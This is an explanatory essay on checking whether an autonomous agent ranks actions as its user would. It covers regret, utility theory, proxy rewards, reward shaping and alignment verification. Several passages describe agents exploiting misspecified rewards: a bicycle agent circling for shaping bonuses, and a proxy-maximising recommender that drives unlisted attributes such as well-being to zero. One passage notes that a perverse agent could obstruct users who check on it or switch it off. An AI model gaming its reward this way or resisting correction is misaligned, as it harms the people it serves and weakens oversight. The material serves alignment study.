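# Checking whether an agent ranks actions as its user would

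## The problem and the ideas needed to state it

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on behalf of a person, the user, without asking permission at every step. In any given circumstances, it ranks its available actions and takes the highest-ranked one. The user's preferences about outcomes also rank those actions, and the agent serves the user only as far as the two rankings agree. Anyone who wants to rely on the agent has to find out whether they agree, usually from a limited number of cases and often without a written statement of what the user wants.

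*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio, 2003) describes a simulated car on a three-lane freeway. When a slower car is in front, the driving program can move left, move right, slow down or cruise, and it picks the option with the highest expected long-run reward. The same program learned to drive under four different reward functions. One penalised every manoeuvre, as a driver carrying a goldfish bowl might want. Of the four cars, that one cut in front of faster traffic the least, but it also kept the shortest following distance, because a driver who resists changing speed tends to creep up on the car ahead. A passenger who wanted a gentle ride may not have wanted the car to follow so closely.

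### Rewards, long-run values and regret

The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents with numerical rewards. A situation, called a state in the technical literature, is the set of circumstances in which the agent must choose. A situation-action pair is one action considered in one situation. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. The reward is the number that the agent's objective assigns to a single step.

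*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An owner has a machine that is either good or worn, and each period the owner keeps it or replaces it. The two situations and two actions make four situation-action pairs. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and leaves it worn next period with probability one half. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and the machine stays worn. Replacing costs 0.5 in either situation and guarantees a good machine next period.

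Later rewards count for less than present ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one period from now and 0.81 if it arrives in two. A reward of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10; with a factor of 0.99, the total is 100. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards.

Two functions describe the expected value of that sum. V(s) is the expected discounted total from situation s onward under a given policy. Q(s,a), the long-run value of a situation-action pair, is the expected discounted total from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation. If a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions with long-run values 6 and 4, then V is 5 and the advantages are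 +1 and −1. For the machine, the best policy is to keep a good one and replace a worn one. The values under that policy are as follows.

| Situation | Action | Reward now | Long-run value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 1.0 | 5.34 | 0 |
| good | replace | −0.5 | 4.31 | −1.03 |
| worn | keep | 0.2 | 4.08 | −0.23 |
| worn | replace | −0.5 | 4.31 | 0 |

For a worn machine, keeping beats replacing by 0.7 on immediate reward, but replacing has the higher long-run value because it buys a good machine worth 5.34 next period. Replacing is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31, against 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08 for keeping the worn machine one more period. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of rewards ranks its actions by long-run value, so this is the ranking to compare with the user's. The advantage gives the same ranking after subtracting the part of long-run value shared by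 every action in a state. A good machine is worth more than a worn one whatever the owner does next, but that difference doesn't affect what the owner should do with either.

Regret is the utility the user loses because the agent follows its own ranking. Suppose the owner hands the machine to an agent whose reward for replacing is −1.2 instead of −0.5, with everything else the same. By the agent's numbers, keeping a worn machine forever is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and replacing it is worth about 1.91, so the agent never replaces. By the owner's numbers, a worn machine is worth 2 under this policy and 4.31 under the best one, so the regret is 2.31. A single mistaken "keep" loses only 0.23, but the agent repeats the mistake every period, and at this discount factor a loss repeated forever adds up to ten times the single loss.

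### Orderings and sizes

The owner's preferences were already given as numbers, but most people's are not, and it matters what kind of number can represent a preference. An ordinal utility records only an order, so any numbers will do as long as preferred outcomes get higher ones. That is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not for comparing averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with two pairs of outcomes, where each outcome within a pair is equally likely. One pair has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and the other has 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of all four outcomes unchanged, but the second pair then has the higher average, 5 to 3.

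Long-run values are averages over chance, since even keeping a good machine carries the risk that it wears out. A user's utilities must therefore measure how much they prefer one outcome to another, as well as the order. The standard way to measure this, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses preferences between gambles. For example, someone might like a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can offer them a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until they no longer care which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

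Suppose a booking agent ranks the destinations in the same order as the traveller but values Bangkok at 0.25. When every option is a certain destination, it chooses as the traveller would. Then it must choose between a sure Bangkok and an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam. The lottery is worth 0.5 to both the agent and the traveller, so the agent takes it, and the traveller gives up a certain 0.75. The agent ranks outcomes as the traveller does but ranks these actions differently, because one of them is risky.

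Not every pattern of preference yields such a scale. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four classical conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
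- Continuity: for any three prospects in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Preferences that meet all four conditions are equivalent to maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions determine that function except for its zero point and unit, so the holiday scale of 0, 0.75 and 1 could equally be 1, 4 and 5. The method gives no way to compare one person's unit with another's, or a user's with an agent's.

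A user can compare the sizes of two preferences without first assigning numbers to them. If they are indifferent between an even gamble on A or D and an even gamble on B or C, they prefer A to B by as much as they prefer C to D. Comparisons between definite trajectories, even without errors, give only the order of the user's preferences. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited data of this kind can be insufficient for finding the best policy when actions have random results.

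A utility over whole histories does not by itself give a reward for each step. For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, that putting the same step in front of two prospects shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor, which is the discount attached to that step. They prove that preferences can be expressed as a reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of what follows if and only if they satisfy all five conditions. Some plausible preferences do not. For example, a user may want the agent to do different things in two successive situations and not mind which thing comes first. The value of the second action then depends on the first, so a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express the preference. The usual fix is to include what the agent did before in the description of the situation.

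People also break the classical conditions, as decades of work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues answer that stating a goal is different from behaving in a way that pursues it. That distinction defends the mathematics, but it is less help to someone who has to infer a user's utility from what the user does.

### Three actions and two agents

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. Numbers make the case more useful, and so does a second agent with a different fault:

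| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent One | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Agent Two | 8 | 10 | 0 |

With all three actions available, Agent One picks A, and the user loses nothing. Agent Two picks B, and the user gets 8 instead of 10. When A is unavailable, Agent Two does better. It picks B, as the user would, while Agent One picks C, and the user gets 0 instead of 8.

Agent One reverses only B and C, and Agent Two reverses only A and B, so a rank correlation gives them the same score, though a correlation of the values themselves gives them different scores. The reversed actions are 8 apart on the user's scale in one case and 2 apart in the other. Because none of the outcomes is risky, the agents' own numbers matter here only through the order they produce. If Agent One's values were 100, 0 and 1, it would make the same choices and the user would lose just as much.

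An observer who watched only the case with all three actions would pass Agent One and fail Agent Two. How bad that verdict is depends on how often A will be missing. If A is missing in a fraction p of cases, Agent One loses the user 8p on average and Agent Two loses 2(1 − p). These losses are equal at p = 0.2. When p is higher, Agent One loses the user more on average, even though it passed the observer's check.

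A correct choice shows which action the agent puts first, but not how it orders the rest. That leaves two possible rankings if there are three actions, and 362,880 if there are ten. This matters in practice because, when Gleave and colleagues wrote, researchers usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. A case like Agent One's is a false positive of that method. A wrong choice does not prove a wrong ranking either, because the method also produces false negatives when the reward matches the user's preferences but training fails to find a policy that does well by it.

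### Building, verifying and measuring

People who work on agreement between users and agents are trying to solve one of three problems, and a solution to one may not help with another.

Building means designing an agent so that it agrees with its user. Shapiro and Gervasio aim for an agent that always chooses the action its user prefers. They set the agent's reward for what it perceives equal to the user's expected utility in the corresponding circumstances. That guarantee lets people trust the agent before it has done anything, provided the assessment of the user was right. In much other research, an agent learns from a person until it converges on that person's values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that this work offers no way to check whether the agent has converged.

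Verification, the paper's subject, is compared to a driving test: it starts with an existing agent, whoever built it, and ends in a yes or a no. The paper counts an agent as aligned if, in every situation, the value the agent achieves under the user's reward function is within a tolerance ε of the best achievable value. A good test is short and rarely passes a misaligned agent or fails an aligned one. In the three-action example, with A sometimes missing, both agents fail at a tolerance of 1. At a tolerance of 2, Agent Two passes and Agent One fails, and at 8 both pass.

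Measuring alignment means finding how aligned an agent is. Brown and colleagues phrase one version of the problem as "How much return would another agent achieve according to my values?" They consider this harder than getting a yes or no answer, which should take far less data. Gleave and colleagues propose another version, which ignores behaviour and computes a distance between the two reward functions. Measurement is less settled than the other two areas. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) says the field still lacks a systematic account of how to define misalignment or measure it.

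Verification and measurement can also give different answers about which agent is better. If A is missing in one case out of ten, the user's average loss is 0.8 with Agent One and 1.8 with Agent Two, so Agent One is better on average. But only Agent Two passes a test that allows a loss of at most 2 in every situation.

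## Building a reward that matches the user's utility when the two perceive different things

A passenger in a self-driving car wants to arrive alive, on time and without feeling sick. The simulated car that Shapiro and Gervasio describe can't sense any of this. It senses its target speed, the presence and relative velocity of six surrounding cars, the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and whether it can safely change lanes. Its reward can depend only on what it senses and does, so someone has to translate the passenger's preferences into those terms.

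Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent with different aims and looks for incentives that will make the agent serve the principal's aims. Shapiro and Shachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, studied the case where the two also lack a common way of describing the problem, because the agent is a machine with a limited set of percepts and actions. They identified conditions necessary for trust between the two and proved by construction that it is always possible to create them. A machine is in one respect easier to motivate than an employee, because its designer writes the whole reward and doesn't have to work around existing wants.

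### Structural and functional alignment

Shapiro and Gervasio's account of this work distinguishes two conditions. Structural alignment holds when the agent can affect the user's utility only through features that its reward also depends on. This condition depends only on which quantities influence which. Functional alignment holds when the agent always chooses the action that the user prefers. Once an agent has structural alignment, its designer can achieve functional alignment by choosing the right numbers in the reward.

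Let x be the situation as the agent perceives it, and y the corresponding circumstances that the user cares about. Structural alignment means that the user's utility is conditionally independent of the agent's action given x, so once x is known, learning which action the agent took gives no further information about that utility. Suppose a passenger cares about crashes and the car senses the gap to the car in front. The gap satisfies the condition if crash risk depends on it alone, regardless of how the car reached it. But if swerving into a twenty-metre gap is more dangerous than drifting back to a gap of the same size, the reward needs another feature.

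The construction has two steps. First the designer equips the agent with surrogates, which are features it can sense that stand in for things the user cares about. Then the designer questions the user and sets each reward to the user's expected utility, or in symbols:

R(x) = E[U(y) | x]

A short calculation shows why this works for a single choice. An action a may lead to various perceived situations, with probabilities P(x | a), and the user's expected utility from it is

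E[U | a] = Σ P(x | a) E[U | x, a] = Σ P(x | a) E[U | x] = Σ P(x | a) R(x).

The middle step drops *a* from the expectation, which structural alignment permits. The last sum is the agent's expected reward. The user and agent therefore assign every action the same value, so they rank the actions identically. The same argument works step by step over a sequence of choices, provided the user's utility is a discounted sum with the agent's discount factor. Bowling and colleagues showed that this is an extra condition on the user's preferences.

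A designer can always achieve structural alignment by choosing x to be the full set of the agent's actions and observations. Since x then includes the action, learning the action separately adds no information.

### The following distance, with numbers

Suppose a passenger assigns a utility of −100 to a crash and 10 to a quick trip without one. With a short gap to the car in front, the risk of a crash is 2%, so the expected utility is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8. A long gap makes the trip safer but slower, and its expected utility is 8. The designer sets the rewards for the two gaps to 7.8 and 8, and the car keeps the long gap, as the passenger would. The car needs no crash sensor, because the reward of 7.8 already includes the risk of a crash.

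A small change in the crash risk can reverse this ranking, though. At a crash risk of p, the short gap is worth 10 − 110p, which is more than 8 when p is below about 1.8%. If the true risk is 1%, the short gap is worth 8.9 to the passenger, and the car hangs back unnecessarily. The designer needs accurate probabilities as well as accurate utilities, and the probabilities may change after the assessment, for example when the road gets wet.

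Now suppose the car can open up a long gap only by braking hard, which lowers the passenger's utility by 3. The reward depends only on the gap, so the agent still chooses the long gap for a reward of 8. The passenger gets a utility of 5 and could have had 7.8, a regret of 2.8. The designer assessed both gaps correctly, but structural alignment fails because braking affects the passenger in ways other than by changing the gap.

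Cutting the reward for a long gap to 5 would fix this choice, but it would cause a new mistake whenever the car can drop back gently. A long gap is worth 8 to the passenger after gentle braking and 5 after hard braking, so no single reward is correct for both. If the designer assumes an even mix and uses 6.5, the car always stays close, even when it could drop back gently. With an accelerometer, the designer can use deceleration as a surrogate for discomfort and set separate rewards of 7.8 for staying close, 8 for a long gap after gentle braking and 5 for a long gap after hard braking. The car then drops back when it can do so gently and otherwise stays close.

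### Why the assessment is costly

Putting everything into x is always possible, but then the user has to judge all of it. A coarse description of the simulated car's situation could record whether each of the six neighbouring positions is empty or holds a car that is slower, faster or about as fast, and which of five bands each of the two distances falls into. That gives 4⁶ × 5² = 102,400 perceived situations, or 614,400 when combined with the car's six actions. A passenger who judged one every ten seconds would need 71 days without a break. Two good surrogates with five levels each need 25 judgements. Shapiro and Gervasio concede that the assessment can become large without good surrogates, and in 2003 they were still exploring ways to shrink it.

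Eliciting anyone's utility is difficult in general, but the user must also judge each step on its own, without counting the later benefits it leads to. R(x) is the reward for one step, and the agent works out the value of later steps itself. A passenger might rate an open left lane highly because it helps the car arrive sooner. If R(x) also rewards arriving, it counts the same benefit twice.

Such double counting can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy reward, which the agent maximises, is correct everywhere except at an instrumental goal, where it is M/20. If the agent can collect M only about once in a hundred steps, it averages M/100 per step by pursuing the terminal goal and M/20 by staying at the instrumental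 one. It therefore stays at the instrumental goal and never visits the terminal one.

Users' answers also depend on what they believe about the agent. *Goal Alignment* (2023) treats this as the central difficulty because people may be wrong about how an agent models the world, so the agent may respond to their instructions quite differently from how they expected. A passenger who thinks the car can detect brake lights three cars ahead may judge a short gap to be safer than it is.

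Inferring preferences from behaviour instead of asking runs into a similar mismatch. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) uses small grid worlds in which some routes depend on notches that a person may overlook. Someone who does may head for the less valuable goal because the better one looks unreachable. A program that assumes the person understood the whole grid will infer that they preferred the goal they reached.

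### What the guarantee covers

Shapiro and Gervasio call the benefit of alignment the "be all you can be" guarantee, meaning that an aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility. The agent's abilities limit this guarantee, so an aligned car that can't detect ice may still skid on it.

An agent can also fall short because it learns too slowly. On the same simulated freeway, Shapiro and Gervasio compared two programs with identical rewards. One considered every feasible action in every situation, more than 20,000 alternatives in all. The other followed a hand-written driving plan that left only 24 situation-action pairs to learn about. They expected the program with the plan to learn faster but end up with less reward, since the plan ruled out many policies. It learned about a hundred times faster and was still earning more reward after 250,000 iterations. Even a perfectly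 aligned reward would have left the program without a plan driving badly for all that time, because the guarantee covers what the agent aims at, not how soon it learns to achieve it.

All four drivers, including the one with the goldfish bowl, used this plan. *Separating Skills from Preference* (Shapiro and Langley, 2002) describes the experiment in detail. The plan fixed which manoeuvres were legal, and each car learned to choose among them from its own reward. The reckless driver earned reward for near misses, but the plan made it brake before it could run into the car in front. The safe driver's reward depended only on the time to impact with the cars ahead and behind. This driver kept the longest following distance of the four and strayed furthest from its target speed.

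These results show that changing the reward alone can produce very different driving. They aren't a test of alignment, since nobody assessed a passenger's utility and compared the car's choices with it. But the safe driver's speed shows how an agent treats a quantity that its reward leaves out. Its reward didn't penalize deviating from the target speed, so it deviated whenever that increased the time to impact, even though a passenger in a hurry would have minded.

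*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies eight simple checks to the driving rewards in 19 publications and reports several common design flaws. The sample includes every paper on the subject found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues.

### When an omitted feature costs more and more

In the braking example the passenger loses 2.8, and a more capable car would not increase that loss. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study when the loss keeps growing as the agent achieves more of its objective.

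In their model, the user cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits the total, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent maximises a proxy utility that depends on some but not all of the attributes. It raises its proxy score gradually, eventually getting as close as possible to the highest feasible score, or raising it without limit if there is no highest one. The model includes no other assumptions about how the agent works.

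Their example is a system that recommends content, with its designers in the role of the user. They care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the agent treats the two attributes within each pair alike. As it improves the proxy, it passes through these states:

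| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The agent first raises its designers' utility from 16 to 20, then lowers it to slightly below 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall for every possible pair of attributes in the proxy.

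If the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. The harm to the designers depends on how low the minimum is. In the table the minimum is zero, so the omitted attributes end at zero, and the designers are only 1.86 worse off than they began.

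The user's loss can be unlimited only if the attributes can fall a long way and the user minds when they do. In an example with two attributes, the proxy includes x and omits y. The constraint is x + y ≤ 0, and the user's utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra unit of an attribute helps less than the one before. As the agent raises x and lowers y, utility first rises from −2.5 at x = −1, y = 1 to −2 at x = y = 0. It then falls to −2.5 at x = 1, y = −1, to about −8 at x = 3, y = −3, and to about −1,024 at x = 10, y = −10. If y can't fall below −1, the user ends up with the same utility they started with, but if y has no lower limit, they can lose any amount.

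Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this happens. For each level of utility u, they consider the set of feasible states in which the user gets at least u. Compact here means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or gives the user less than u. If the set is compact for every u, then every proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings the user's utility to u or below, whatever u is, as long as the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the sets aren't all compact, some proxy that omits an attribute avoids this outcome.

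The main step of the proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u to the user. From that state, the agent can get a higher score by lowering the omitted attribute and raising one that the proxy includes. The highest scores therefore all lie outside the set of states acceptable to the user, so an agent that keeps improving its score has to leave that set.

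The compactness condition can fail. If the user's utility in the two-attribute example were simply x + y, the agent could exchange y for x forever without lowering the user's utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check, based on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of constraint used up by increasing it. The sets are compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and increasing an attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint. Diminishing returns of this kind are common enough to take the result seriously, but it assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources, and a feature that the agent has no reason to sacrifice is in much less danger.

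An agent that stopped in the third row of the table would have served its designers perfectly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) therefore lists the result with other work on protecting against bad objectives by limiting an agent's optimising power. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score rises smoothly through 6, 10 and 14 without showing that the best point has passed.

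Putting every attribute into the reward isn't sufficient either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent trained to value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, with accurate data on both. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. For some ways of trading the two off, the agent's best plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. This is a failure of functional alignment, because the reward includes both attributes but assigns the wrong numbers to them.

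### Holding things constant and checking in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to make the agent leave every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the user's own utility with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the user. But there may be no gain available. In the recommendation example, with diversity and well-being held at 7, revenue and engagement are already at their best feasible values of 1 each, so the agent cannot improve either. It is also unclear how to make an agent preserve many things that nobody has listed. Existing attempts penalise changes to the world as a whole, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain hard to build.

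The other remedy is to let the user replace the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help without further assumptions, because a sufficiently perverse agent could wipe out diversity for a tiny rise in revenue before the user can first intervene. Switching the agent off immediately is the only instruction that is safe for every possible agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, one that lowers an attribute omitted from the proxy only as far as necessary to raise the proxy.

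If the agent is efficient, the user should put the attributes with the highest sensitivities into the proxy. If utility and constraint are also smooth and suitably curved, every gain in the proxy within some region around the current state is a gain for the user. In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the designers chose the right proxy. Their mistake was to keep using it after all four attributes reached 5, when it was no longer right.

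The checks have to be frequent enough that the agent stays within the safe region between them. If revenue and engagement go from 1 to 7 between two checks, the designers find a utility of 16 both times and miss that it reached 20 in between.

Even frequent checks can leave the user short of the best outcome. Suppose three attributes stand at 3 and the fourth at 8.54, for a utility of 17.54. Three attributes now tie for the highest sensitivity, so a proxy limited to two of them no longer has a guarantee. Combining the remedies solves this. At each check, the user names the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the agent holds the others constant. The agent first changes a 3 and the 8.54 to 6.40 each. It then changes another 3 and one 6.40 to 5 each, and does the same with the remaining 3 and 6.40. Utility rises from 17.54 to 18.81, then 19.40, and finally 20, the maximum. Zhuang and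 Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to an optimum.

It needs the assumptions of both remedies and is demanding for the user. At every check, users must identify the attributes that matter most and least, even though the problem began because people can't list everything they care about. They must also remain able to intervene, which requires an agent that doesn't obstruct them.

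Shapiro and Gervasio proposed a less demanding kind of interaction for their car. A passenger who disliked what it was doing would say "Slow down!", and the program would raise its estimated value for slowing down in that context and lower the one for cruising. They had not yet built this system, but they predicted that corrections would become rarer and then level off at a rate set by the best policy the car could express. They expected extra features to lower that rate but slow learning.

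A user can also limit what the agent decides. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs an agent's alignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of acts available to it. It finds that trusting an agent with every possible problem requires near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its beliefs, but delegating decisions in a particular context can be worthwhile with much less. The passenger who hates hard braking could set the following distance and let the car choose the lane.

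## What counts as agreement, and which differences are harmless

Shapiro and Shachter's construction sets the agent's reward equal to the user's expected utility. An agent can choose well without so exact a match. Doubling every reward changes no choice, and some other harmless changes make a reward look entirely different, while some changes that look minor reverse decisions. Anyone comparing two rewards therefore has to work out which differences are harmless, and that depends on how much agreement they want.

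### Four grades of agreement

Suppose the user's utility is a discounted sum of rewards, so that the user and the agent each have a reward function. The two functions can agree to four degrees, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Best actions: in every situation, the same actions have the highest long-run value, assuming the best policy afterwards.
- Order within situations: in every situation, the long-run values put all the available actions in the same order.
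- Order of policies: for any two policies, including ones that choose at random, both functions give the higher expected total to the same policy, or both give a tie.
- Utility: the discounted totals of all trajectories from a given start are the same under both functions, apart from a positive scale and a shift.

Each grade of agreement implies all the weaker ones but none of the stronger ones. A policy's value is its average total reward over trajectories, so agreement on utility implies agreement on policies. An agent that orders all the actions correctly also ranks the best action first. The step from policies to actions is less obvious and needs a theorem, which Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

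The agent that ranks A, C, B for a user who ranks A, B, C has the right best action and the wrong order.

An agent can rank the actions in every situation as its user would and still rank two policies in the wrong order. Suppose the owner whose machine is either good or worn uses an agent with its own rewards: 0 for keeping a good machine or replacing a worn one, −0.2 for replacing a good one and −1 for keeping a worn one. The agent keeps good machines and replaces worn ones, as the owner would, and because each situation has only two actions, their full rankings match. But suppose a maintenance contract allows only two policies, replacing the machine every period or never replacing it. Starting from a good machine, constant replacement is worth −5 to the owner and never replacing is worth about 3.45. Under the agent's rewards, they are worth −2 and about −8.18, so the agent chooses constant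 replacement, which leaves the owner about 8.45 worse off than never replacing. Real agents often miss the best policy because they lack training rather than because of a contract, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies.

Agreement on all policies doesn't guarantee agreement on utility either. Keeping a good machine gives the owner a reward of 1 whether or not it wears out. If the agent's reward is instead 2 when the machine stays good and 0 when it wears out, the average is still 1 because the two outcomes are equally likely, so every policy keeps its value. But individual trajectories can differ. In two of them, the owner keeps a good machine once and then replaces it every period, but the machine survives the first period in one and wears out in the other. Both trajectories total −3.5 for the owner, while for the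 agent they total −2.5 and −4.5. No change of scale or shift can make equal totals unequal. This disagreement doesn't harm the owner, because chance, not the agent, decides which of the two trajectories occurs.

### Scaling and potential shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every long-run value by that constant, so it preserves all four grades. The other important harmless change came out of attempts to speed up learning. An agent rewarded only at a distant goal may take a long time to find it, so trainers add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles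 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Klassen's simplified version has a row of positions leading to a goal. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for every step forward, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle can collect reward forever without reaching the goal. The fix is to score the positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and make the bonus equal to the change in score. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back now subtracts 3, so the round trip gives −2, as it did without the bonus.

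Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any score for each situation, and let s′ be the situation that follows s. Potential shaping changes the reward to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see the effect on long-run values, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

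[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials, the first part shrinks to zero. So every trajectory that starts in s gains exactly −Φ(s), whatever the agent does on the way. Averaging over the trajectories that begin with action a and then follow a given policy yields

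Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), and likewise V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the advantages don't change. Every policy loses the same amount from a given start, so the best policy stays the best.

Shaping can give an agent extra reward for going round in circles, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out in correcting a popular explanation of this result. If the potential is −10 everywhere and the discount factor is 0.9, every step earns an extra −9 + 10 = 1, including steps around a circle. After discounting, the extra rewards add up to 10 under every policy, so circling gives the agent no advantage.

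Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If someone adds anything other than potential shaping to a reward, the addition makes a bad policy look best in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this to cases where the designer knows certain things about how the environment behaves. But shaping is harmless only if the designer and the agent use the same discount factor. Suppose the designer shapes with 0.9, gives one situation a potential of 100 and all others 0, and the agent discounts at 0.8. Entering that situation adds 90 to the reward, and leaving it a step later subtracts 100, which the agent discounts to 80, so each visit is worth an extra 10 to the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that a mismatch of this kind can change the best policies whenever actions affect what happens next.

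### Comparisons within and between situations

Give the good machine a potential of 2 and the worn one a potential of 0. Replacing a worn machine, which used to cost 0.5, now earns −0.5 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3. Keeping a good machine earns 0.8 if it stays good and −1 if it wears out. The rewards look nothing like the owner's, and the long-run values under the best policy become these:

| Situation | Action | Original value | Value after shaping | Advantage, before and after |
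|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | keep | 5.34 | 3.34 | 0 |
| good | replace | 4.31 | 2.31 | −1.03 |
| worn | keep | 4.08 | 4.08 | −0.23 |
| worn | replace | 4.31 | 4.31 | 0 |

Four situation-action pairs allow six comparisons. The two within a situation stay the same, so the agent still keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one. All four comparisons between situations change. Both actions with a good machine now have lower values than both actions with a worn one. Before, keeping a good machine had a higher value than either action with a worn one, while replacing a good machine had a higher value than keeping a worn one and the same value as replacing a worn one. Other potentials could put any two pairs from different situations in either order without changing the agent's choices.

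The owner surely prefers a good machine to a worn one, and although this preference can vanish from the values, it still shows in the decision to pay for a replacement. When the agent considers replacing a worn machine, it adds the reward for that step to the discounted value of the good machine it will get. Shaping raises the reward by 1.8 and lowers the discounted value by 1.8, so their sum stays the same. To know how much the agent wants to reach a situation, one has to look at both numbers together, and comparing actions in the earlier situation does this.

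Only comparisons between actions in the same situation affect what the agent will choose, and they are a small share of all possible comparisons. With ten situations and four actions in each, there are 780 ways to compare two situation-action pairs, of which 60 are within a situation. A score that pools cases across situations can therefore consist mostly of comparisons that don't affect any choice.

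The size of a gap between actions in one situation can still be compared with the size of a gap in another. Replacing a good machine loses about 4.5 times as much as keeping a worn one, and neither scaling nor shaping changes that ratio. The ratio helps decide which of two flawed policies is better, as in the maintenance contract.

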